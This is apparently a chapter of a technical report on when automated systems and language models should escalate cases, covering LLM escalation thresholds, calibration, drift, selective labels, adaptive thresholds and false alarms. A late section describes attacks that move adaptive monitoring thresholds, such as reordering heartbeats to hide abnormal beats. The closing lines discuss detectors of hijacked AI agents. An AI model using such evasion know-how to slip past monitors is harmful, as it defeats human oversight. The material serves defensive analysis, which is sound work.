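### How language models decide to escalate

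DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether language models escalate when they should. The models in their tests escalate to a person, so the results apply most directly to an agent that can refer a case to a clerk, or to a system that uses a language model as its trigger. Unlike ordinary code, which compares a number with a threshold its designers chose, a language model has a threshold that is hidden until somebody measures it.

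The experiments used eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The main tasks came from four large sets of recorded human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction again and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

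In most trials, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also told the model how accurate a simple rule was on similar cases, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied the stated accuracy to see how sure each model had to be before it acted. They then fitted a line to the results and defined the model's implicit threshold as the stated accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

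These thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%. GPT-5-mini, at 53%, usually acted even when the stated accuracy was barely above 50%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B were above 100%, meaning that their fitted lines predicted escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen3.5 model had a threshold of 81%, compared with 56% for the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini's was 38 points below that of the smaller GPT-5-nano. The prompts in these trials gave no costs, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a firm that replaced one model with another from the same family could sharply change its escalation rate, even if it changed nothing else.

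To estimate how accurate each model believed itself to be, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju left out the sentence about accuracy and recorded how often the model escalated. They then looked up the stated accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 (66%) pairings of a model with a type of case. The method infers belief from behaviour and is rough because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose. The count also treats overconfidence of one point the same as overconfidence of forty.

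GPT-5-mini shows how biases can cancel out. Its estimated confidence in its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but ranged from 38 points too low for loan applications to 27 points too high for online comments. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimated confidence, at 97%, yet was among the models most inclined to escalate. Measuring a model's confidence therefore doesn't show how often it will escalate.

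DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two models' behaviour. They counted an error as four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs in the prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

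Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. Either change helped GPT-5-mini, possibly because its reasoning can't be switched off completely. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, versus 250 for the others.

Fine-tuning (further training on worked examples) worked much better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the stated accuracy, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

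The model had learned the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy. When the prompt no longer stated the accuracy, the model made up a figure, typically 75–85%, and calculated correctly from it. Its score on the hotel and loan tasks fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact accuracy matters most. So training can teach a model to apply the cost rule, but somebody still has to supply a calibrated probability.

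### A limit on missed errors

*Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) derives a limit on missed cases from calibration. In this system, a small neural network processes every reading in a data stream, such as readings from the sensors on a jet engine. When a risk score crosses a threshold, the system calls a language model for a diagnosis. This resembles ordinary code that calls an agent, except that the neural network also produces an uncertainty estimate.

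Suppose that at every possible score, the true probability of a critical event is within ε of the score. The trigger fires when the score exceeds θ, and r is the share of all cases that are critical. Then:

- The probability that a case is both critical and missed is at most θ + ε.
- The share of critical cases that the trigger misses is at most (θ + ε)/r, or 100% if that is lower.

Every case that doesn't fire the trigger has a score of θ or less, so its true probability of being critical is at most θ + ε. The average probability over those cases is also at most θ + ε, so critical cases that the trigger misses make up at most θ + ε of all cases. Dividing by r gives the limit on the share of critical cases missed.

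For the invoices, a critical case is one the code gets wrong, so r is 2% and θ is 6%. Even with perfect calibration, (θ + ε)/r is 300%. The miss rate can't exceed 100% anyway, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trigger will catch any bad invoices. A sharper proof from the same assumptions couldn't do better, because the constant 2% score satisfies them with ε at zero and misses every bad invoice.

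The limit is informative only when θ + ε is smaller than r. To guarantee that the trigger misses no more than a tenth of the bad invoices, the firm would need θ + ε to be 0.2% or less. It would then have to escalate invoices with a chance of error far below the 6% at which escalation becomes worthwhile. The trigger in the original invoice example misses only a tenth because it ranks invoices well, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee.

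The theorem also requires ε to be the largest error at any score, and an average such as the ECE can hide a large error. Suppose a score is exact except for the 100 invoices scored 1%, 50 of which are bad. The ECE is only about 0.005, but ε is 0.49, and the trigger misses a quarter of the day's bad invoices. In Wang's engine data, the ECE ranged from 0.061 to 0.142 across four methods, but Wang cautions that these averages cannot be put into the formula.

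The worst case is also hard to verify. Any limit on the error at every score would also be a limit on ECE, and Rossellini and colleagues cite mathematical results showing that data alone generally can't establish a useful upper limit on ECE when scores vary continuously.

In Wang's tests, a better trigger than calibrated uncertainty was an anomaly score, which measures how far the engine's behaviour departs from normal. With this score, the system had to call the language model on only 6.2% of readings to keep misses below 5%. Adding the uncertainty estimate to the score raised that share to 25%, and uncertainty alone also did poorly. The theorem doesn't cover the anomaly score because the score is not a probability. Wang recommends using the anomaly score as the trigger and calibrated uncertainty as an additional safeguard.

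The main results come from simulated engines, and other data might favour a different signal. For invoices, an anomaly score could measure how far an amount differs from what the supplier usually charges. The score would need testing against known errors, since an unusual amount may be correct.

### Confident errors

A threshold can only separate cases that have different scores. If a bad invoice has the same score as thousands of sound ones, the trigger can catch it only by escalating all of them. For example, an invoice from a new supplier that matches an old supplier's rule may get the same score as a correct match.

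Lehmann and colleagues measured how often this happens in classifiers of satellite and aerial images. They degraded the images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur, and tested whether declining the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy on the rest. The improvement shrank to zero as the degradation became more severe. For a few models, declining predictions slightly lowered accuracy, because the declined predictions were right more often than the ones the system kept.

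Part of that decline occurred because even perfect selection had less accuracy to gain. With clean images, the models were right 84% of the time, so perfectly selecting the worst 10% could have raised accuracy by about nine points. Under the heaviest cloud, they were right only 15% of the time, and perfect selection could have added less than two points. Lehmann and colleagues also report that the whole confidence ranking fell short of a perfect one by 0.038 on clean images and 0.187 under moderate cloud. Judging from the average accuracies, a random ranking would have fallen short by roughly 0.15 and 0.37, respectively. Confidence was therefore still somewhat informative under moderate cloud, but considerably less so than on clean images.

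The confident errors are clearer evidence. Averaged over 15 models and all the types of damage, 9.9% of predictions were wrong with a confidence above 90%, on images whose internal representation had shifted more than usual. A trigger that escalates only predictions below 90% confidence would miss all of these errors. The models were image classifiers tested under artificial damage, so the percentage can't be applied to invoices, but the same problem arises with any score that rates a wrong result as safe.

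Asking a language model how sure it is doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven small models to answer two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on school science and one on common misconceptions, and to state their confidence. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated only because they were more accurate, while their stated confidence hardly changed.

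Even when a model was accurate, its stated confidence could fail to distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.509, about the same as guessing. The highest AUROC of any model on either set was 0.655.

Shen also proves that temperature scaling cannot calibrate some of these models. Scaling can move a stated confidence towards or away from 50%, but not across it. If a model's stated confidence is always above 50% and its accuracy is below 50%, scaling leaves an ECE of at least the difference between 50% and its accuracy. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which answered 22.4% of the misconception questions correctly, that minimum is 27.6 percentage points, and the measured ECE after scaling was 28.3 points.

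Platt scaling also adds an offset, which lets it push confidence below 50%. For Gemma3-1B on the science questions, it reduced the ECE from 68.7 points to 3.0. But it preserved the order of the scores, so the AUROC stayed at 0.516, close to chance. A calibrated score that ranks at chance has to be nearly the same for every question, so Gemma3-1B's scores became much like the constant 2% score for invoices.

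Shen's models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to the much larger models that many agents use. But scale and extra training don't necessarily remove the problem. Zollo and colleagues cite several studies in which the later stages of training made reasoning models overconfident. *HACK* (2025) also singles out cases in which a language model is highly certain of a wrong answer even though it has the knowledge to give the right one. A second attempt might fix such an error, but a trigger based on certainty would never start one.

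To catch confident errors, a trigger needs information that the original score leaves out. Lehmann and colleagues suggest measuring how far an input lies from the training data, using the model's internal representation instead of its stated confidence. Ordinary code can do the equivalent by checking the result separately, such as by comparing the bank account on an invoice with the one the supplier registered.

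### Triggers without a score

A format check gives only a pass or a fail, but the firm can still calibrate it by measuring the error rate in each group. In the original invoice example, the code was wrong on 27% of the invoices that fired the trigger and 0.21% of those that didn't. Those two rates are the trigger's calibrated scores, and they fall on either side of 6%, so the trigger is consistent with the cost rule, at least on average. If the code were wrong on only 4% of the invoices that failed a check, the firm would save money by ignoring the check.

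With only two scores, the firm has no useful threshold to adjust. It can add a check, remove one, or divide the groups further, for instance by supplier or amount. All invoices within a group have the same score, so the trigger can't pick out the riskier ones among those that pass.

An output can pass a format check even when much of its content is wrong. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six language models extract data from PDF documents into a fixed format. On one type of document, 90% of the outputs had a valid format, but only 12.5% of the content passed a comparison with the correct answers. On financial reports, which had 369 fields to fill in, none of the outputs had a valid format. The same format check would therefore have let most errors through on the first type of document and escalated every financial report. Ordinary code would make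 different mistakes from language models, but a firm would still have to measure the error rates separately for each type of document.

Checks on meaning catch more errors, but they can also reject correct data. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, check data extracted from invoices and receipts at three levels. The output must have the right structure, each value must appear in the document's text, and the amounts must add up to within 0.5%. They use these checks to filter training data, but a system could also use them to decide when to call an agent.

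Even after a person had corrected the data by hand, 3.5% of the documents in one collection and 4.5% in another failed the arithmetic checks. For a firm with 10,000 similar documents a day, that would mean 350 to 450 escalations a day even if the extraction were perfect. Some escalations would still be warranted, because the most common cause of failure was that the program confused decimal points with commas when it converted text to numbers, which left the code with the wrong amount. Other failures came from unreadable figures, discounts that the format couldn't represent, and receipts whose own arithmetic was wrong.

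The arithmetic checks can also pass because data is missing. Hemmer and colleagues skip any equation in which a value is missing and cannot be worked out from the others, so a document with more gaps gets fewer checks. An invoice that adds up but goes to the wrong supplier also passes.

The error rate among the cases that pass is harder to obtain, because issue trackers under-represent silent failures, as *FailureAtlas* (2026) argues for systems that run language models. A firm that estimated its error rates from issue trackers would end up with an overconfident trigger.

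Repeating the work can also help indicate whether a result is correct. Zollo and colleagues train a confidence score by having a language model answer each question twice and recording whether the answers agree. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, but the two tend to occur together, so the score can be trained without knowing the correct answers. The method can't work on deterministic code alone, because the code gives the same result every time, whether right or wrong.

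The firm could instead run the agent on a random sample of invoices and record how often it disagrees with the code, but the agent makes mistakes too. If the code were wrong on 2% of invoices and the agent on 5%, and their errors were independent and never matched, they would disagree on about 6.9%. If the firm treated every disagreement as an error by the code, the average invoice would appear to exceed the 6% threshold, and the firm would send everything to the agent. The firm would need a clerk to settle the disagreements before using them to calibrate the trigger.

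## Triggers that go wrong as conditions change

A firm calibrates its trigger on past cases, so the calibration holds only while new cases resemble the old ones and the system handles them in a similar way. Later changes in the inputs, the code, the agent or the costs, known as drift, can make the trigger unreliable even if nobody has edited it.

### Four kinds of drift

The table changes one thing at a time in the invoice example. At the start, the trigger fires on 90% of bad invoices and 5% of sound ones. The break-even point is the threshold from the cost rule.

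| | Escalations a day | Bad invoices left with the code | Break-even point | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 670 | 20 | 6% | $3,010 |
| Inputs: a new kind of error spoils 200 more invoices | 670 | 210 | 6% | $12,510 |
| Code: a fix removes 100 of the errors the trigger caught | 670 | 20 | 6% | $3,010 |
| Agent: its error rate doubles to 10% | 670 | 20 | 11% | $4,685 |
| Costs: an agent run costs $2.50, up from $0.50 | 670 | 20 | 10% | $4,350 |

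The escalation rate stays at 6.7% throughout, so a firm that watches only that rate would notice none of these changes.

In the first example, some suppliers start listing prices without tax, so the code pays them too little. Their invoices pass the trigger's tests as often as before, so the trigger fires on only 10 of the 200, and the other 190 are underpaid. Other input changes do affect the escalation rate. If a supplier that sends 1,000 correct invoices a day drops an optional field, and all of its invoices start failing a format check, the firm gets about 950 more escalations a day at $3 each. The escalation rate jumps to 16.2%, although the code still pays those invoices correctly.

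In the second example, a developer fixes the code's handling of partial deliveries. Those invoices still go to the agent because the trigger tests whether a delivery was partial, not whether the code handled it correctly. The firm saves nothing until it also narrows the trigger, which would save $300 a day. A trigger that fires on failures would escalate fewer invoices after such a fix without being changed, but it can also escalate fewer after a harmful change. Suppose a developer makes the code use the closest matching order number whenever a lookup fails. The error signals stop and the escalation rate falls, so the log looks better even though the firm is making wrong payments.

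A change in the agent normally can't affect how often the trigger fires, because the agent starts work only afterward. The exception is a system in which a language model decides when to escalate, since even models from the same family can have very different thresholds. But a change in the agent's error rate can make the old threshold wrong. If the error rate doubles, invoices that the code has a 6% to 11% chance of getting wrong become cheaper to leave with the code. If it falls to 1%, the break-even point drops to 2%, and the firm leaves invoices with the code that are now worth escalating.

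The handover rate doesn't adjust when costs change either. In a chain with several handovers, a new price for the last model can change where the earlier thresholds should be set. Bouchard shows that when a cascade's thresholds are optimal, the ratio of expected accuracy gain to expected further cost is the same at every handover. If the last model becomes more expensive, so does the first handover, because some of the cases it passes on will reach the last model.

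Wang concludes that modest changes in the price of a model call don't require a new threshold. When a missed event cost 100, the best threshold for a basic trigger didn't change until that price rose from 0.01 to 50. But that threshold was the lowest Wang tried, so a lower one might have been better at some prices, and the trigger still missed about 80% of critical events. For two other kinds of trigger, the best threshold rose by about 50% and 110% when the price doubled from 5 to 10.

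### Cascades with damaged inputs

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested how a cascade handles degraded images. A small image classifier answered first and passed the image to a larger one if its confidence was below 0.7. They trained both models on clean photographs, which they also used in a final stage that taught the small model to be less confident when wrong. For the test, they damaged images with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, at five levels of severity, and kept the threshold at 0.7.

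The small model in such a cascade may confidently accept damaged images that it should pass on, or it may become too unsure and pass on so many images that the cascade stops saving anything.

On clean images in ten categories, the small model was right 75.2% of the time, the large one 94.1% and the cascade 92.2%. Noise cut the cascade's accuracy to 58% at the mildest level and 38% at the worst. The large model was still right 84% of the time under the mildest noise, so it remained a useful fallback. But the small model's confidence became a worse guide to which images to pass on. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.69 to 0.35. Mitra and colleagues estimate that this decline lowered the cascade's accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

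With a hundred image categories, the fallback model failed too. The cascade's accuracy fell from 74.4% on clean images to about 10% under the heaviest noise. Neither model did better than that at this noise level, so no threshold could have helped. The language model fallback at SF Express, which lost more accuracy on recent cases than on older ones, may have had a similar problem.

In a further test, the damage built up gradually over 30 frames, and the cascade became less accurate but escalated less. On the ten-category images, accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%, while the share of images passed to the large model fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. The predictions also changed less from frame to frame, so the cascade looked more stable as it got worse. All the escalation rates that Mitra and colleagues report under damage are lower than on clean images, so their results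 show confident acceptance but not excessive deferral.

A neural network can report a confidence level, which ordinary code lacks, and noise can distort it. A firm that scans paper invoices may use a neural network to read them and escalate when the network's confidence is low. If the scanner gets dirty, the network could misread amounts with high confidence, and the escalation rate might fall.

### Abstaining when the data shift

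Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which team should receive a support ticket. The model gives each option a probability, and the system abstains if the estimated risk of error is too high. This rule is an escalation trigger if an agent takes over whenever the system abstains.

Saeed and colleagues set the threshold with a statistical test. They tried candidate thresholds on cases with known answers, from strict to lenient, and kept the last one for which they could be 90% confident that the error rate among answered cases was below a target. This guarantee applies only to new cases that resemble those used to set the threshold. They also tested the thresholds on nine shifted datasets, which included unfamiliar subjects, changes in how often each answer was right, requests that no listed option covered,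 and reworded or reordered options. Each model was trained three times, which made 27 tests per model. The table gives the results for a target error rate of 10%.

| Rule for abstaining | Tests over the target, Qwen3-0.6B | Tests over the target, Qwen3-4B | Inputs answered, Qwen3-0.6B | Inputs answered, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top option | 15 | 5 | 43% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction (answers only if one option is plausible) | 14 | 9 | 54% | 74% |
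| Learned uncertainty score | 5 | 3 | 38% | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 | 6 | 33% | 60% |

The learned score combined several signals, such as the gap between the two most likely options and the number of options. It missed the target much less often than the top probability did, while answering as many inputs or only slightly fewer. The full system also sorted inputs by how far they were from familiar data and used a stricter threshold for unfamiliar ones, but this made little difference. All these rules escalate a large share of inputs. With the learned score, the smaller model would pass 62% of shifted inputs to the agent, and the larger model would pass 44%.

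With a 5% error target, the full system on the smaller model had no violations, but only because it abstained on every shifted input. Saeed and colleagues had too few labelled cases to certify an error rate that low.

Distance from familiar data, used alone, did about as well as chance at predicting which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some familiar-looking questions. This is evidence against a general rule of sending unfamiliar cases to the agent, even though an anomaly score was the best trigger in Wang's engine data.

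Distance was more useful for raising an alarm about the stream as a whole. A detector that added up small deviations over time caught at least 97% of shifts to new subjects or to requests that weren't covered, usually within about a dozen inputs. When only the frequencies of the right answers changed, detectors based on distance or confidence caught 0 to 1% of the shifts, because each input still looked normal and the model's confidence was unchanged. A test that compared how often the model chose each option in its last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies caught 95% of these shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 inputs. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unshifted streams, respectively.

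A firm could apply the same idea to ordinary code by tracking the share of invoices each rule settles. If a rule that usually settles 5% of invoices suddenly settles 15%, the inputs or the code have probably changed, even if no invoice has an unusual score.

An alarm doesn't show which response will work. When the alarm went off, Saeed and colleagues' system switched to a stricter threshold. On general knowledge questions, this reduced the share of streams with an error rate above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On requests that the options often didn't cover, the share for the smaller model rose from 20% to 38%. The stricter threshold reduced the share of inputs that model answered from 14% to 5%, but the remaining answers were no safer.

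### Sepsis alerts in the pandemic

Hospitals met this problem on a large scale in 2020. Many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a statistical model that scores patients' risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts around the time of each hospital's first Covid-19 case, using a threshold of 6 throughout and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

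| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

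Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, which explains part of the rise in the share. If only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would have made the share 14%. But there were also 410 more alerts a day. Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the alerts were right, so the extra ones may have been false alarms or may have identified seriously ill patients. Even when an alert was correct, the hospital's response could have suited the patient poorly, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly around bacterial infections.

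Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. But the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could be badly wrong. Staff would also have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covered another set of hospitalizations, found about six false alerts for every true one at a threshold of 25, counting each hospitalization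 once.

The four health systems supplied data from the period right after they introduced the new version. The results therefore show how much thresholds differ between places but provide little evidence of how well a threshold keeps working over time.

### Learning only from escalated cases

A firm can retrain the trigger on recent cases to correct for drift, but it often learns the true outcome only for the cases it escalated. In the invoice example, nobody examines the 9,330 invoices that stay with the code. If the firm records them all as correct, the 20 bad payments among them enter the training data as sound invoices, and the retrained trigger gets worse at catching that kind of error. After the suppliers' change in tax practice, 210 bad payments a day would be mislabeled this way.

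Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also affects child protection hotlines, where the outcome is observed only if a person decides to follow up on a call (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021).

Leaving out the unexamined cases doesn't solve the problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows that a model trained only on examined cases can rank the rest backwards. This can happen when people choose which cases to examine using information the model doesn't have.

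Suppose 1% of ordinary-looking invoices carry the wrong bank account, and nothing on the invoice shows the error. Clerks hear complaints from suppliers and send the agent half of these bad invoices, but only 0.5% of the sound ones. Of 10,000 ordinary-looking invoices, the agent then gets about 50 bad and 50 sound. A score trained on these cases would give an ordinary-looking invoice a 50% chance of being bad, though only about 0.5% of those left with the code are bad. If the firm escalates every odd-looking invoice and 10% of them are bad, the score would rank ordinary-looking invoices as five times as risky as odd-looking ones.

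Schubert and colleagues tested this on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Only patients whom doctors send for an invasive test get a definite diagnosis of a blocked artery. Three models trained on tested patients had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing.

Some of the drop may have occurred because the outcome was treatment of the artery for tested patients but a serious heart problem or death within 30 days for untested ones. Schubert and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison, which trained models on different diagnoses and tested them all on the same outcome in untested patients. Models for heart attacks that clearly show on an ECG had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while a model for unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.310.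 The reversal also appeared in a simulation that used exact probabilities, so collecting more examined cases would not remove it.

Standard statistical corrections give more weight to examined cases of the kinds that are rarely examined. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such corrections often fail here, even when the model has all the information that the people choosing the cases had. If the trigger has a fixed threshold and never fires on invoices that score below 6%, there are no examined invoices of that kind to give more weight to. The firm needs outcomes for some invoices below the threshold, which it could get from random audits.

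A more accurate system collects outcomes more slowly. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), language models passed doubtful questions to human experts and learned from the experts' answers. Halfway through a test on school mathematics, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had collected 9,901 answers, while a more accurate one with 4 billion had collected 2,649. With fewer answers, the system's estimate of the better model's accuracy was less certain, so it kept sending some kinds of question to the experts unnecessarily.

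Even the outcomes of escalated cases can mislead. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a correct warning can look like a false alarm because doctors respond to it and the patient recovers. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that retraining on such data can remove a useful signal. The bias can also make alerts look more accurate than they are. In the newer sepsis study, a patient counted as a case only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may itself have prompted those orders.

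Ordinary code makes the first of these biases avoidable. After the agent corrects an invoice and the right payment goes out, the firm can run the code on that invoice without paying, to see what it would have done. This shows whether the escalation was warranted, but it gives no information about invoices that were never escalated.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

An adaptive threshold changes during operation, so nobody has to notice the drift and set a new value. Each time Wang's engine-monitoring system calls the language model, it can use the risk score and the model's diagnosis to adjust the threshold before the next reading.

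Wang compared a fixed threshold with three updating rules on simulated engine data. Online gradient descent moves the threshold slightly in the direction that would have lowered the cost. For invoices, it would raise the threshold after a needless escalation and lower it after an error. LinUCB sets the threshold from the current uncertainty and recent anomaly scores, and learns how much weight to give each. A percentile rule typically sets the threshold so that a fixed share of recent scores is above it.

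The table shows how many steps each rule took to settle after a gradual change and after a sudden one. Regret is a rule's extra loss compared with the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight.

| Rule | Steps, gradual change | Steps, sudden change | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | – | – | 0.423 |
| Percentile | 195 | 267 | 0.231 |
| Online gradient descent | 148 | 201 | 0.189 |
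| LinUCB | 103 | 142 | 0.163 |

All three rules had 45% to 61% less regret than the fixed threshold. LinUCB settled fastest, probably because it could use signs of the change as well as its costs. If a firm's error rate rises, the percentile rule still escalates the same share of invoices, even though more of them need the agent.

These are averages over five runs on simulated engines. Feedback on invoices would be slower, since a supplier may take weeks to complain about a wrong payment. Wang's algorithm also learns only from escalated cases, because it adjusts the threshold only after a call to the language model. A missed event therefore doesn't change the threshold, and if the threshold rises above every score, the adjustments stop.

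Gradient descent is also slow to respond to a change after a long quiet period. In Wang's version, the adjustments shrink with the square root of the number of steps, which lets the threshold settle but makes the ten-thousandth adjustment a hundredth of the size of the first for the same error. Wang's mathematical limit on regret under changing conditions assumes that the system restarts the threshold whenever it detects a change, so it depends on a good detector. Most of the detectors that Saeed and colleagues tried missed changes in the frequency of the right answers.

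A firm could instead approve each update only after testing it. Saeed and colleagues did this for updates to the model itself, and found that the outcome depended on what the test measured. An earlier version of their system updated the model only when its performance on new data had declined. It never adapted to one new kind of request because the model was already handling those requests adequately, although an update would have raised accuracy by 17.5 to 26.2 points. A check that looks only for decline would likewise miss an agent that has improved enough to justify a lower threshold. The later version tested whether an update helped, but it rejected updates that had improved the larger model by 2.5 to 7.5 points, because with only 80 test cases such gains could have been due to chance.

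### Moving a threshold from outside

An adaptive threshold adjusts to its inputs, so anyone who sends those inputs can influence it. A supplier could send a run of unusual but correct invoices. Each would count as a needless escalation and raise the threshold, and the code might then handle a later bad invoice without passing it to the agent.

Security researchers have studied this risk for years in systems that detect unusual activity. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) analyses attacks that plant data to shift what a detector treats as normal. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes two ways planted data can cause harm, by making a system adapt to a change that isn't real or by stopping it from adapting to one that is.

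More recent evidence suggests that an attacker may not need to plant anything. In *ConformalShift*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) tested a heart monitor that adjusts its threshold for flagging a possible ventricular beat, a kind of abnormal heartbeat. The threshold becomes more lenient after the monitor misses such a beat and stricter after it catches one. They changed only the order in which genuine heartbeats reached the monitor, moving each by at most four or eight places.

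The targets were abnormal beats that the monitor flagged when the heartbeats arrived in their original order. Reordering the earlier beats hid four of six targets with one classifier and six of ten with another, while random reordering hid 4.4% and 12.0%, respectively. On a second set of recordings, the attack hid five of 15 targets with each classifier, compared with about 5% for random reordering. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the four-of-six result runs from 30% to 90%. The attacker also had to control the order of transmission and work out how the monitor would respond.

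The monitor's threshold could move only within set limits and kept drifting back towards its starting value. The attack worked despite these two safeguards, which a designer might rely on, because a small shift at the right moment was enough. Halving how far a heartbeat could move reduced the successes from four of six to one of six on the first set of recordings, but only from five of 15 to four of 15 on the second.

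Reordering would have had no effect on a fixed threshold. A firm therefore has to weigh the harm from a threshold that becomes outdated against the risk that somebody manipulates one that adapts. That risk depends largely on how much of the data one outsider supplies. A supplier that sends 1% of the invoices has little influence on a threshold shared by all suppliers. Setting a separate threshold for each supplier can help when the score's bias differs between them, but each supplier then provides all the data that moves its own threshold.

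## False alarms, rare errors and alert fatigue

Improving the code can make its trigger harmful, because false alarms become a larger share of escalations as the code makes fewer errors. This happens even if the trigger works exactly as before.

### When errors become rare

Suppose the developers improve the invoice code so that it gets 20 invoices a day wrong instead of 200. If the trigger still fires on 90% of bad invoices and 5% of sound ones, it will fire on 18 bad invoices and 499 sound ones each day.

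| | 200 errors a day | 20 errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 670 | 517 |
| Warranted escalations | 180 (27%) | 18 (3.5%) |
| Bad invoices the agent repairs | 171 | 17 |
| Sound invoices the agent spoils | 24 or 25 | 25 |
| Wrong payments without the trigger | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong payments with the trigger | 53 or 54 | 28 |
| Daily cost without the trigger | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Daily cost with the trigger | $3,010 | $1,650 |

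With the better code, the agent spoils more invoices than it repairs, and the firm would save about $650 a day by switching the trigger off. At these rates, the trigger saves money only if the code makes more than about 35 errors a day. Below that, the average chance that an invoice it selects is bad falls under 6%, the break-even point from the cost rule.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem. Let b be the base rate, s the share of bad cases on which the trigger fires, and f the share of sound cases on which it fires. Then:

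share of escalations that are warranted = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When b is small, f affects the warranted share far more than s does. If the trigger caught all 20 bad invoices, the share would rise only from 3.5% to 3.9%. If it fired on 0.5% of sound invoices instead of 5%, the share would return to about 27%. If the trigger still fired on the kinds of invoice that the developers had fixed, there would still be 670 escalations a day, and the share would fall to 2.7%.

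*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about alarms for computer break-ins. The base-rate fallacy means judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forgetting how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real.

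The same problem affects detectors of hijacked AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on one with an AUROC of 0.936. When 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, only 24% of its alerts were correct. When one run in a thousand was an attack, only 0.4% of another detector's alerts were correct.

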